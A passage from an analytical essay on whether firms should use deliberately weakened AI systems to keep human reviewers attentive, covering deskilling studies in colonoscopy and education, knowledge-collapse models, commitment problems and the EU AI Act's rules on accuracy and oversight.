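The paper's general result requires that, near the threshold, a better AI slows learning by a larger percentage than it widens the gap in output between more and less skilled people. Skill must also fade quickly enough. According to the paper, the problem is therefore more likely with advanced or newly learned skills than with basic ones, which people rarely lose. The paper cites a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI were not significantly more productive and scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding. Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted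 its suggestions by hand kept more of what they learned than those who handed the work over to it.

### Who bears the loss

The model assumes that people ignore how today's effort affects their later skill, although the paper finds that output can fall even when they plan ahead. A recruiter who expects to leave next year may reasonably ignore this effect, since the firm will bear most of the loss. The firm may also ignore it if the people it trains tend to leave for competitors. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* cites a model by Siderius, Shumsky and Taylor in which the most profitable arrangement can reduce long-term skill.

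People may also lose skill unevenly. In one version of the model, skilled people are better at telling when the AI has failed. Suppose the AI fails in 20% of cases, and working on a case is a burden equal to 30% of the output that the work would save if the AI had failed. A novice who cannot spot the failures will make no effort, because her work would save only 20% of that output on average. An expert who can spot them works on exactly those cases and stays in practice. Over time, the staff can split into a skilled group and an unskilled one, with few people in between.

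Degrading the AI until it failed in more than 30% of cases would get the novices working again, but it would also give everyone worse help. Teaching novices to recognise the AI's failures would give them a reason to work on those cases without making the AI worse.

### When everyone draws on the same knowledge

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar extend the problem from one person's skill to a community's knowledge. They conclude that limiting an AI's accuracy can raise welfare.

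In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Effort produces both kinds. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system and also helps other engineers if she writes up the solution, but her reward comes almost entirely from the fix.

The AI in the basic model gives advice about particular cases but adds nothing to general knowledge. As its advice improves, people study their own cases less and so contribute less to what everyone knows, while existing knowledge goes out of date. Nobody has a reason to make up the shortfall, because one person's contribution is negligible. People also need general knowledge to make use of advice about a particular case, so as that knowledge shrinks, they have even less reason to study their own cases.

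If X is the precision of general knowledge, its next value X′ follows

1/X′ = 1/(X + λ_G × I × e) + Σ².

Here I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ_G is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. The next table illustrates the long-run outcome when a decision is worth 1 if both kinds of knowledge are right and nothing otherwise. Welfare is the chance of getting both right, minus a penalty of e²/2 for effort e. The table uses I = 10, Σ² = 0.25, a prior precision of 0.5 about each case, and a value of 1 for both learning rates.

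| Precision of the AI's advice | Effort | General knowledge right | Particular case right | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.27 | 86% | 62% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 80% | 80% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 72% | 89% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 65% | 94% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 49% | 98% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 21% | 99.9% | 0.21 |

Long-run welfare peaks when the AI's precision is between 1 and 2. If the best available AI has a precision of 5, a regulator could raise long-run welfare from 0.48 to about 0.65 by adding random noise to its advice. Users would object because welfare jumps to about 0.85 when that AI first arrives, while general knowledge is still plentiful.

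The outlook is worse if effort responds very strongly to rewards. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when the elasticity of effort is above 4, general knowledge can fall past a tipping point and then shrink to nothing. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by about a third. They propose temporarily banning the AI's advice to rebuild general knowledge, then permanently capping the AI's accuracy to preserve it.

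This is the strongest theoretical case for degradation so far, because it favours a moderately accurate AI over both the most accurate one and none. But it supports regulation rather than a firm acting alone. A firm that weakened its own AI would bear all the harm, while most of the benefit would go to others unless its staff learned mainly from one another. Acemoglu and colleagues also understate the harm of the remedy, because they judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future. The harm from a ban of any finite length, however severe, averages out to zero.

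Sharing knowledge more widely is a better remedy in the model, and it requires no loss of accuracy. In the example with a precision of 5, raising the number of people who pool their knowledge from 10 to 100 lifts welfare from 0.48 to 0.76, more than the best cap achieves. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, also prefers this remedy and calls the proposed limits politically infeasible. It notes that nobody has measured the elasticity that collapse depends on, but it accepts partial evidence of the mechanism, including a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. That figure measures activity, though, and some of the missing posts may have been easy questions that taught nobody anything new.

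The critique also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that AI can make real discoveries where a computer can check the results, as in formal mathematics, and they relax the assumption in an extension. In that extension, general knowledge never disappears entirely, although more accurate advice still reduces it. In another extension, AI helps people pool what they know, and if it does this well enough, the original result may not hold.

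### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

Medicine offers a direct test of whether people lose skill, because doctors sometimes work without an AI they normally use. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting polyps in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

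Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to The Hospitalist, the rate fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts.

The study can't establish that the AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The fall persisted after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they warn that selection bias and confounding could still affect the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal or other changes over time might explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient, which matters more for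 cancer, was the same in both periods.

Even if the AI was responsible, three months is a short time for endoscopists with decades of experience to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the AI's markers and searched less carefully without them. Romańczyk himself speculated that over-reliance explained part of the fall, Rogelberg (2025) reports for *Fortune*. Such a lapse might be easier to reverse than a true loss of skill, but the study did not follow the endoscopists long enough to show whether it was.

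A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had an AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The table gives the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
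|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The AI helped the inexperienced group while it was on, but there was no clear sign that they learned from it. It did not help the experienced group at all.

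The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm and could miss a decline in finding the smallest ones. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice over about two years, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Still, Pedersen and colleagues followed the same people for longer, and their result makes the Polish one seem less general. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, likewise calls its findings a reassuring signal. Hospitals have no good reason yet to buy a worse AI to protect their endoscopists' skill.

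### Hints instead of answers

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or with no AI. They then took an exam without AI.

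| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | no significant difference |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did better during practice and worse afterwards, as the skill model predicts. The tutor largely removed the harm, but pupils who used it knew no more afterwards than those who had practised alone, despite scoring far higher in practice. A firm that judged its trainees by the work they produced with an AI could seriously overestimate their skill.

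The tutor was better informed than the ordinary chatbot, because the researchers had given it the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes. It protected learning by leaving part of the work to the pupil, not by being less reliable. Pupils who copied answers from a less accurate chatbot would have got no extra practice and would have learned some of its mistakes.

### Practising without the AI

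A firm can also leave the AI as it is and have people work without it some of the time. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration sent airlines a safety alert that encouraged them to let pilots fly manually more often, both in training and when the workload was low. The agency had found an increase in manual handling errors, and warned that continuous use of automatic systems does not reinforce the skills pilots need when they take over. Thirty years earlier, Bainbridge had suggested that industrial operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical.

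In the skill model, switching the AI off periodically can work better than weakening it. Suppose the firm in the earlier example has an AI with a = 2. Using it every day gives a long-run output of 1.75. Weakening it slightly doesn't help, because novices make no effort until a falls below 1. The best weakened AI, with a ≈ 0.25, gives only 1.68. If the firm instead keeps the full AI but switches it off one day in five, average output rises to 1.90, including the lower output on those days. Switching it off one day in three gives 1.93.

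On days without the AI, novices work at full effort, and on the other days everyone gets its full benefit. The advantage depends on how good the AI is. With an AI at a = 1, switching it off half the time gives the same output in this example as using an AI half as good. The calculation also assumes that people work hard on their days without the AI, but a recruiter who can put off difficult applications until it comes back will learn little.

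Spending some time without AI may not be enough to maintain skill. The Polish centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others because of a trial already under way, so their endoscopists regularly worked unaided. If the AI caused the decline in detection, it did so despite that practice. However, nobody told the endoscopists to treat those days as training, and the study didn't compare different schedules. A useful experiment would assign some staff to regular unaided practice with feedback, others to an AI that is always on, and others to a weaker AI, then test all of them without AI a year later.

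### When a skill is no longer worth keeping

Whether practice is worthwhile depends on what people would lose without it. In the example, practice stops being worthwhile once *a* exceeds about 4.6. At that point, a novice with the AI produces about 2.8, while an expert working alone produces 2. The threshold is that high because experts in the example always add something to the AI's work. If they added nothing while the AI was running, their skill would matter only when it was unavailable.

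The case for preserving unaided skill as a fallback can be weak, as colonoscopy shows. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If a centre with that benefit switched the AI off for a fifth of its patients, average detection would fall by 1.6 points. Even if this practice prevented all of the 6-point decline in unaided detection seen in Poland, the gain during outages affecting 1% of patients would add only 0.06 points to the average.

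Practice without the AI could still be worthwhile if endoscopists' skill also matters while the AI is on, for example in bringing hidden parts of the bowel into view. Such practice would also have less of a downside where the AI adds little, as with the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, but a centre in that position has little reason to use the AI.

Flying is different because a rare failure can do so much harm. A pilot who cannot take over when the automatic systems disconnect may crash, while a few minutes of manual flying in calm conditions costs the airline very little. If a recruiter's AI breaks down, the firm can usually wait a day for it to be fixed.

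The recruiter's skill is therefore worth preserving mainly for what it adds while the AI is working, such as spotting a doctored CV. The firm will also need somebody who can judge whether the next version of the AI is any good, but it could keep a few people in practice for that without making the AI less reliable for everyone else.

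## What limits the choice in practice

Even if a weaker AI would help in theory, the firm must know how its staff will respond, keep them from using a better AI, stay within the law, and justify the added errors to the people who suffer them. Some of these requirements apply to every kind of degradation, and others to only one or two.

### Knowing how the recruiter will respond

The firm's best choice depends on how well the recruiter works alone, which it may have to guess. Suppose the best available AI has E = 0.6, α is 0.8 and the AI has the final decision. If the recruiter would always find her favourite without help (b = 1), the firm gets 0.80 without the AI and 0.73 with it. If she would succeed only 70% of the time, it gets 0.56 without the AI and 0.69 with it. So the firm loses 0.13 if it wrongly removes the AI and 0.07 if it wrongly keeps it. By this calculation, which uses the formulas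 of Athey and colleagues, the firm should remove the AI only if it is at least 64% sure that she would always find her favourite without help.

The firm could run a trial in which some recruiters get the strong AI and others get a weaker one or none. With about 300 decisions in each group, it could probably detect a difference of ten percentage points in how often the groups were right. But in Dell'Acqua's experiment, the results with the two imperfect AIs were only one point apart. Detecting a difference that small would take about 29,000 decisions in each group, and he had about 1,300. The firm would also have to find out which decisions were right.

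A trial may also show that the recruiters differ in diligence, in which case the firm would want to give the AI only to the less diligent ones. A diligent recruiter who wants the AI could then get it by working carelessly during the trial.

### Hiding the AI's true reliability

A less accurate AI makes a recruiter work harder only if she knows it is less accurate, whereas she can see for herself when she has no AI. Suppose the firm cuts E from 0.6 to 0.1 for the diligent recruiter above. If it tells her, her effort rises to 0.9 and the firm gets 0.75. If it keeps the change secret, her effort stays at 0.4 and the firm gets 0.39. An antagonistic AI has the same weakness, since she won't work to avoid a bad suggestion she doesn't expect.

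She might not notice the change for some time. If an AI's verdicts fall from 85% to 75% accurate, she needs to know whether roughly 90 of them were right before she can tell the drop from bad luck. If she reads only one application in ten, that takes 900 applications, and about 80 extra errors get through before then. Noticing could take even longer, because Spatola found that people who already rely on a system can miss even its obvious errors.

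People don't seem naturally suspicious enough to make up for this. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged who was lying with help from AIs of low, medium or high quality. When participants didn't know the AI's accuracy, they overestimated that of the low- and medium-quality AIs and judged only the high-quality one's accuracy correctly. They relied less on the weaker AIs once they learned how accurate these were. A firm that wants a weak AI to make people more careful therefore has to tell them that it is weak.

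The opposite deception, keeping the best AI and claiming that it is mediocre, is more tempting. In the earlier example with a true E of 0.75, it raised the payoff from 0.80 to 0.85. But the lie makes the recruiter read more applications, and by reading them she learns how good the AI is. If the firm describes an 85% AI as a 75% one, a recruiter who reads everything will find out after about 100 applications. She then has reason to doubt whatever the firm tells her about its systems, including true warnings.

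### Keeping the promise

An honest firm still has to convince the recruiter that it won't change its mind. Suppose it promises to use no AI. She believes it, works at full effort and always finds her favourite, who is worth 0.80 to the firm. If the firm then runs an AI with E = 0.6 anyway and lets the AI's choice stand, it gets 0.92. But if she expects this, she cuts her effort to 0.4 and the firm gets 0.73, the same as if it had made no promise.

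A firm would be tempted to go back on the other arrangements too. If it has given the recruiter the final say, it would like to take it back once she and the AI have each found someone, because the AI's choice is worth 1 and hers only 0.8. If it uses an antagonistic AI, it would like to replace the AI's unwelcome suggestion with a better one after she has done her work.

The firm can make its promise more credible by not buying the better AI, or by signing a contract for a fixed version. A long working relationship also helps, if she can see when the firm breaks its word. The firm gains 0.12 once by breaking the promise. If she never trusts it again, it loses 0.07 on every later vacancy, so after two more vacancies it has lost more than it gained.

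Being seen to keep the promise may matter more than keeping it every time. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) examines a cooperation game in which people can use an AI to commit themselves to a moral choice. The commitment is weaker when the other side sometimes can't see it. A small chance that the user bypasses the AI weakens it less, and people may still find the AI attractive when fewer of the others are willing to cooperate. Hiring is a different setting, but the firm's payoffs follow a similar pattern. If the recruiter knows that the firm will secretly run the AI on one vacancy in ten, her effort falls only to 0.94 and the firm's average payoff is 0.77. If she can't tell whether the firm ever keeps its promise, she should assume that it never does, and the payoff is back at 0.73.

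Planted errors require less trust in the firm because a recruiter can check whether it plants them as often as it said. In the earlier scheme, a careful recruiter earns a bonus about once every 62 applications. If the firm is planting errors at the stated rate, she has less than a 1% chance of checking 300 applications without earning one.

### Suppliers, rivals and other AIs

In the 2020 model, the firm chooses E freely, but a firm that buys its AI depends on what the supplier sells. The supplier may replace an old version with a more accurate one, and it has little reason to sell a deliberately worse one. Even products that keep people attentive without losing accuracy may be hard to sell. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

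If a firm does better without the AI, a rival that gives the AI to equally diligent recruiters will make worse hires. The competitive threat comes from a rival that dismisses its recruiters and uses the AI alone. With E = 0.6, the AI alone brings in 0.60 per vacancy, compared with 0.80 for a diligent recruiter without AI. The rival comes out ahead if a recruiter's pay per vacancy exceeds 0.20, or a fifth of what the best hire is worth.

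The recruiter can also undo the firm's choice by consulting an unapproved AI. Suppose the firm uses no AI, and she asks a chatbot to find the applicant she would like best. If it succeeds 60% of the time, she cuts her own effort to 0.4. Her payoff, net of effort, rises from 0.50 to 0.68, while the firm's falls from 0.80 to 0.61. The firm would have done better with its own AI, at 0.73, because that AI looks for the applicant the firm wants. A chatbot would also weaken an antagonistic AI by giving her a fallback she likes better.

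Planted errors have the same weakness, because she could run every verdict past a second AI and collect the bonuses for whatever it catches. The firm would benefit if the second AI also caught the real errors, but two AIs with similar training might make the same real errors and differ only on the planted ones.

A ban may have some effect. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025) treats employees' use of ChatGPT as a source of moral hazard, because they may save effort while exposing the employer to risks it doesn't know about. It cites a 2024 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which attributed low use of language models at work mainly to restrictions from superiors. This suggests that many employees obey such rules, but they might not obey one meant to make them work harder. The tools have also become much more useful since 2024, so breaking the rule now saves more effort.

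The firm might instead allow other AIs and require staff to disclose when they use them. This can also discourage staff from using good advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who forms her own view and then sees an AI recommendation that contradicts it. If nobody can see her choice, she accepts the recommendation whenever her confidence in her own view is below, say, 70%. If evaluators can see it and she expects them to mark her down for relying on AI, she may accept only when her confidence is below 55%. When her confidence is between the two levels, she keeps her own answer even though the AI's is more likely to be right.

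*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found a loss of this kind in an experiment on people's concern for how they appear to others. People in the group where that concern was present followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew it was 85% accurate, and the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time. They didn't put in more effort, although the task offered little reward for it.

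### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU's rules for high-risk AI don't apply yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. A system already on the market when the rules take effect is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Cars and lorries come under separate vehicle legislation, and most of the Act's high-risk duties don't apply to them directly.

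The Act puts most of the relevant duties on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is not necessarily the highest possible, and must perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. The Commission's *Article 13* page says those instructions must be complete and correct, and must mention any foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected accuracy. A provider therefore can't secretly weaken a system or understate how well it performs. The consistency requirement also makes it hard to vary a system's reliability from day to day to keep people watchful.

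Whether a provider may openly sell a weakened AI is less clear. The European Commission's *Article 9* page requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and a provider that deliberately adds errors seems to be doing the opposite. Its best defence is in the same article, under which providers must consider how the Act's requirements interact and strike an appropriate balance between them. One of those requirements is effective human oversight, which the Commission's page on Article 14 describes as meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider could argue that a less accurate AI with an attentive recruiter leaves less risk than a better AI with an inattentive one. It would need evidence for this, and the remaining risk would still have to be acceptable.

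The law's history gives that defence little support. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament named safety by design, appropriate training and meaningful oversight as the way to overcome automation bias. For remote biometric identification, an especially sensitive use, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify each match separately, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. In both cases, lawmakers responded to the weaknesses of human checking without calling for a less reliable system.

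The firm, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as defined in Article 79 of the Act. Article 26 does not oblige the firm to buy the most accurate product, so it may choose a less accurate one that meets the Act's requirements. Adding errors to a product it has bought is riskier, because doing so may depart from the provider's instructions. If the change amounts to a substantial modification, the firm takes on the provider's duties as well.

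The Act doesn't mention making an AI less reliable to keep people attentive, and no court can have applied these rules to that practice yet, so the following table is an inference from the Act's wording.

| What the firm does | How it fits the Act |
|---|---|
| Uses no AI | No conflict |
| Buys a less accurate AI that meets the requirements | Probably allowed |
| Has errors added to an AI and says so | Doubtful without evidence that total risk falls |
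| Weakens the AI secretly or misstates its accuracy | Conflicts with Articles 13 and 15 |
| Withholds advice in some cases | Probably allowed if the instructions provide for it |
| Plants errors and removes them in time | Easier to defend, since nobody is meant to suffer from them |

How strictly the authorities test human oversight will matter a great deal. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could record that the recruiter has a button for overruling the AI, but not whether she ever reads an application, so the firm would gain no legal benefit from keeping her attentive. An experiment could show that she catches more errors with one system than with another, and a firm with a weaker AI would need that kind of result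 to defend using it.

Proving a breach would also be difficult. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that to show a recruiter relied too much on the AI, an authority often has to know what the right decision was. For many decisions, that is hard or impossible to establish.

### A deliberately biased AI

Some of the biases an antagonistic AI could use to annoy a recruiter are illegal. EU law generally forbids employers to treat applicants worse because of their sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. If a recruiter prefers young men and the firm gives her an AI that marks them down to provoke her, the firm is discriminating against young men, and her bias in their favour does not excuse it.

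The firm could choose a trait that the law doesn't protect, such as a degree from a university she dislikes. But a neutral rule can also be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Getting staff to read applications may well be a legitimate aim, but it would be hard to call the bias necessary when the firm could pay staff for the errors they catch instead. The bias would also create a problem for the system's provider, because the AI Act requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, and to prevent and correct them. The European Parliament and Council have now given deployers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct such biases, under strict conditions, but have not required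 them to do so.

An AI that is merely less accurate could also discriminate, depending on how the firm weakens it. Reversing verdicts at random affects everybody at the same rate, but training the AI on less data would probably do the most harm to groups that already have few examples in the data.

### People who never agreed to the added errors

The firm weakens the AI for its own benefit, but applicants, patients and other road users suffer many of the errors and have no say in that choice. Under Article 26, the firm must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI to help make decisions about them, and must tell its workers before it introduces one. It doesn't need the applicants' consent, and Article 26 doesn't require it to tell them that a better AI was available.

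A defender of degradation can reply that these people may face fewer errors overall. Suppose a strong AI gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong and an inattentive recruiter catches 10 of them, leaving 40 wrong decisions. A weakened AI gets the same 50 wrong plus another 50, but the recruiter is now alert and catches 70% of each group, leaving 30 wrong decisions. Before anyone knows whose application the AI will misjudge, every applicant faces a 3% risk instead of 4%, so they would all have reason to agree to the weaker AI if asked.

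This is a good argument, but it holds only if the errors fall on people at random. In the example, the alert recruiter spares 25 people whom the old arrangement would have harmed, but 15 others suffer from errors the strong AI would not have made. If those 15 mostly come from one group, such as applicants with foreign qualifications, that group's risk may have gone up, and its members have no reason to agree. The new errors could also be more serious than the old ones, which matters more in a hospital than in a recruitment office.

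The argument also compares the weakened AI only with a strong AI used by an inattentive recruiter. If planted errors or a better bonus made her equally alert with the strong AI, she would miss only 15 errors. The other 15 people would then suffer for no purpose. To justify the weakened AI to them, the firm would have to show that it had tried these alternatives or had good reason to expect them to fail.

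The evidence would have to come from final decisions after human review, because a higher rate of caught errors may only mean there are more errors to catch. It would have to cover wrongly rejected applicants as well as bad hires, count errors separately for each group, and continue long enough to show that the recruiter stays alert. Dell'Acqua's experiment falls well short of this, since its one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. For driving, even collecting the evidence is a problem, because a company can test its drivers safely in a simulator, but a trial in traffic puts people at risk who never volunteered for it.

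### How quickly the answer changes

As AI improves, a firm's reason for avoiding the better system may disappear. The error rate on the fact-checking task used by Agarwal and colleagues gives a rough idea of the pace in one kind of decision. It roughly halved in two years, from 26.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 13.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, although Sol could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't.

Degrading the AI was a bad choice for this task even with the older model, and it is a much worse one with Sol. In 2024, withholding the AI's predictions from people who made every decision lowered their accuracy by about 3 points. With Sol, it would lower their accuracy by about 14 points, if people working alone still did as well as in 2024 and the researchers' estimate for people using Sol is right.

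A firm with an excellent recruiter may have had more reason to avoid AI at first. With α = 0.8 and b = 1 again, suppose the AI starts at E = 0.5 and the share of cases it misses also halves every two years.

| Years from now | Reliability of the AI (E) | Firm's payoff with the AI | Gain from using no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 |
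| 4 | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.09 |

In this example, the case for going without AI lasts two years. It may end sooner at a firm that already uses AI, because the staff may have lost some of their skill. If the recruiter's success rate without AI has fallen to 80%, an AI with E = 0.5 is already worth having.

Improvements in an AI can also create a reason to degrade it. In the earlier example of a bonus for every correct verdict, the firm gains from making its AI worse only if the AI errs in between 1% and 2.5% of cases. An AI that errs in 5% of cases is too unreliable for the problem to arise. If its error rate halves every two years, it enters that range after two years and leaves it a little more than two and a half years later. A firm that foresees this can avoid the need to degrade the AI by changing the contract in time.

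People's behaviour may also change. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that users will learn when to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines, so designs based on today's behaviour would address a passing problem. They reply that the comparison is weak because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that she has to follow and authorise as it works. They also point to growing numbers of people who report trouble staying attentive to AI's work. Those reports show that the problem exists now, but not whether it will last.

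A trial of how recruiters respond to an AI is therefore valid only for a limited time. At the pace shown in the table, a firm that tested its staff today and waited three years to test again would spend the third year refusing an AI that would have improved its hiring.
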